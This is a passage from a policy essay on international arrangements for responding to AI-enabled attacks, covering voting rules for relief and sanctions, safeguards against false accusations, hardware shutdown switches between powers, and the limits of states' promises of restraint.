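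The objection is much stronger for sanctions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might let a large majority overrule any single state if they were uncertain enough about which state that would be. But the United States and China can have little doubt that they would be among the main suspects. They would most likely tolerate a relief scheme but stay out of a sanctions scheme, which would leave the victim with no agreed penalty for its most dangerous attackers.

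A majority or a victim might also abuse help that starts automatically. To get money, a government could blame hackers for the failure of a neglected power station, or a group of rivals could accuse an innocent state. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council stop an abusive request for inspection. It also lets the council consider, after an inspection, whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. Governments have hardly tested either safeguard. An AI assurance could add a limit on how much the official may spend before a vote, so that a false alarm would waste some money but would not hurt an innocent state.

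Mistaken sanctions would do more damage, and the reverse trigger makes them harder to correct because the accused needs nine partners to stop them. An expiry date would protect the accused, but it would also let the violator's friends block renewal. The IEA has a compromise for oil emergencies. Its staff check every month whether the emergency continues, and if they find that it has ended, the measures lapse unless governments vote to keep them. Under a similar rule for sanctions, a wrongly accused state would depend more on a fair investigator than on support from other governments.

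The only country able to help may also be the violator or its close partner. Oil again gives some idea of how concentrated the ability to help can be. According to IFRF's *IEA*, a summary of the agency's statement of 19 March 2026, the United States and Japan were supplying 252 million barrels to that month's emergency release of stocks. The next three contributors, Canada, Germany and France, were supplying less than 58 million between them. The best AI systems come from even fewer countries. If the United States were the violator, an American company would need its government's goodwill to help repair the damage.

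Placing help in advance is the best way to stop a violator from blocking it, but it only partly solves the problem. Rebuilding a grid takes electricians, spare parts and clean software, which many countries can supply, and older models may be good enough for much of the work. Shutting out an attacker who keeps finding new flaws is harder, because the victim might need a model nearly as capable as the attacker's. If only two countries had such models and one was the attacker, the victim would depend on the other, which would help or refuse for its own reasons.

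Finally, a vote cannot make a powerful state obey. In May 2016, European Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker said France had received leeway on its budget "because it's France" (Guarascio, Reuters). If the Commission hesitated to fine a friendly government over a deficit, an official would surely hesitate to name a nuclear-armed state as an attacker.

This objection is right about stopping the attack, but it mostly doesn't apply to relief, because the vote decides what other states do and the violator doesn't have to agree to anything. Some researchers would rely on hardware instead of votes. Aarne and Petrie discuss licences that would let each group of states disable much of the others' computing power, and Scher and colleagues mention switches with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's chips. These mechanisms would give the two leading powers leverage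 over each other. A state that had given up frontier AI would have no such leverage unless it also held a switch, and neither power has an obvious reason to give it one.

Such states might get some influence by acting together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could share one place among the "approvers" who must sign any new rules for AI chips. Each set of rules would expire after a few months. The group could refuse to sign looser rules until a violator had compensated its victim. To prevent blackmail, a majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, so the group could block changes but not shut down everyone's chips.

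### What voting rules cannot cure

A better voting rule lets willing governments act together without the violator's permission. It doesn't give them the evidence, skills or money they need, or make unwilling governments act. It also can't show in advance that a leading state will keep its promise of non-use.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether such a state could prove to its adversaries that it will not use powerful AI to "trample" them. One option is a "foreclosure guarantee", which might limit what its future AI systems could do or would be inclined to do. But developers don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of request. Outsiders would also have to rule out secret data centres, and the leading state would want to hide how it built its models.

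A state could also use a frontier model to design a new weapon and then attack with the weapon alone. A guarantee limited to the AI system would not cover that attack, so *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that the limits might have to extend to any technology the system helped to create.

A promise of help has the same problem. If it covered only attacks by AI, a victim of the new weapon would get nothing. If it covered every weapon that AI had helped design, it might soon apply to almost any modern attack. The states making the promise would then have something close to a general military alliance with every country that had given up frontier AI, the kind of commitment the nuclear powers refused to put in the NPT.
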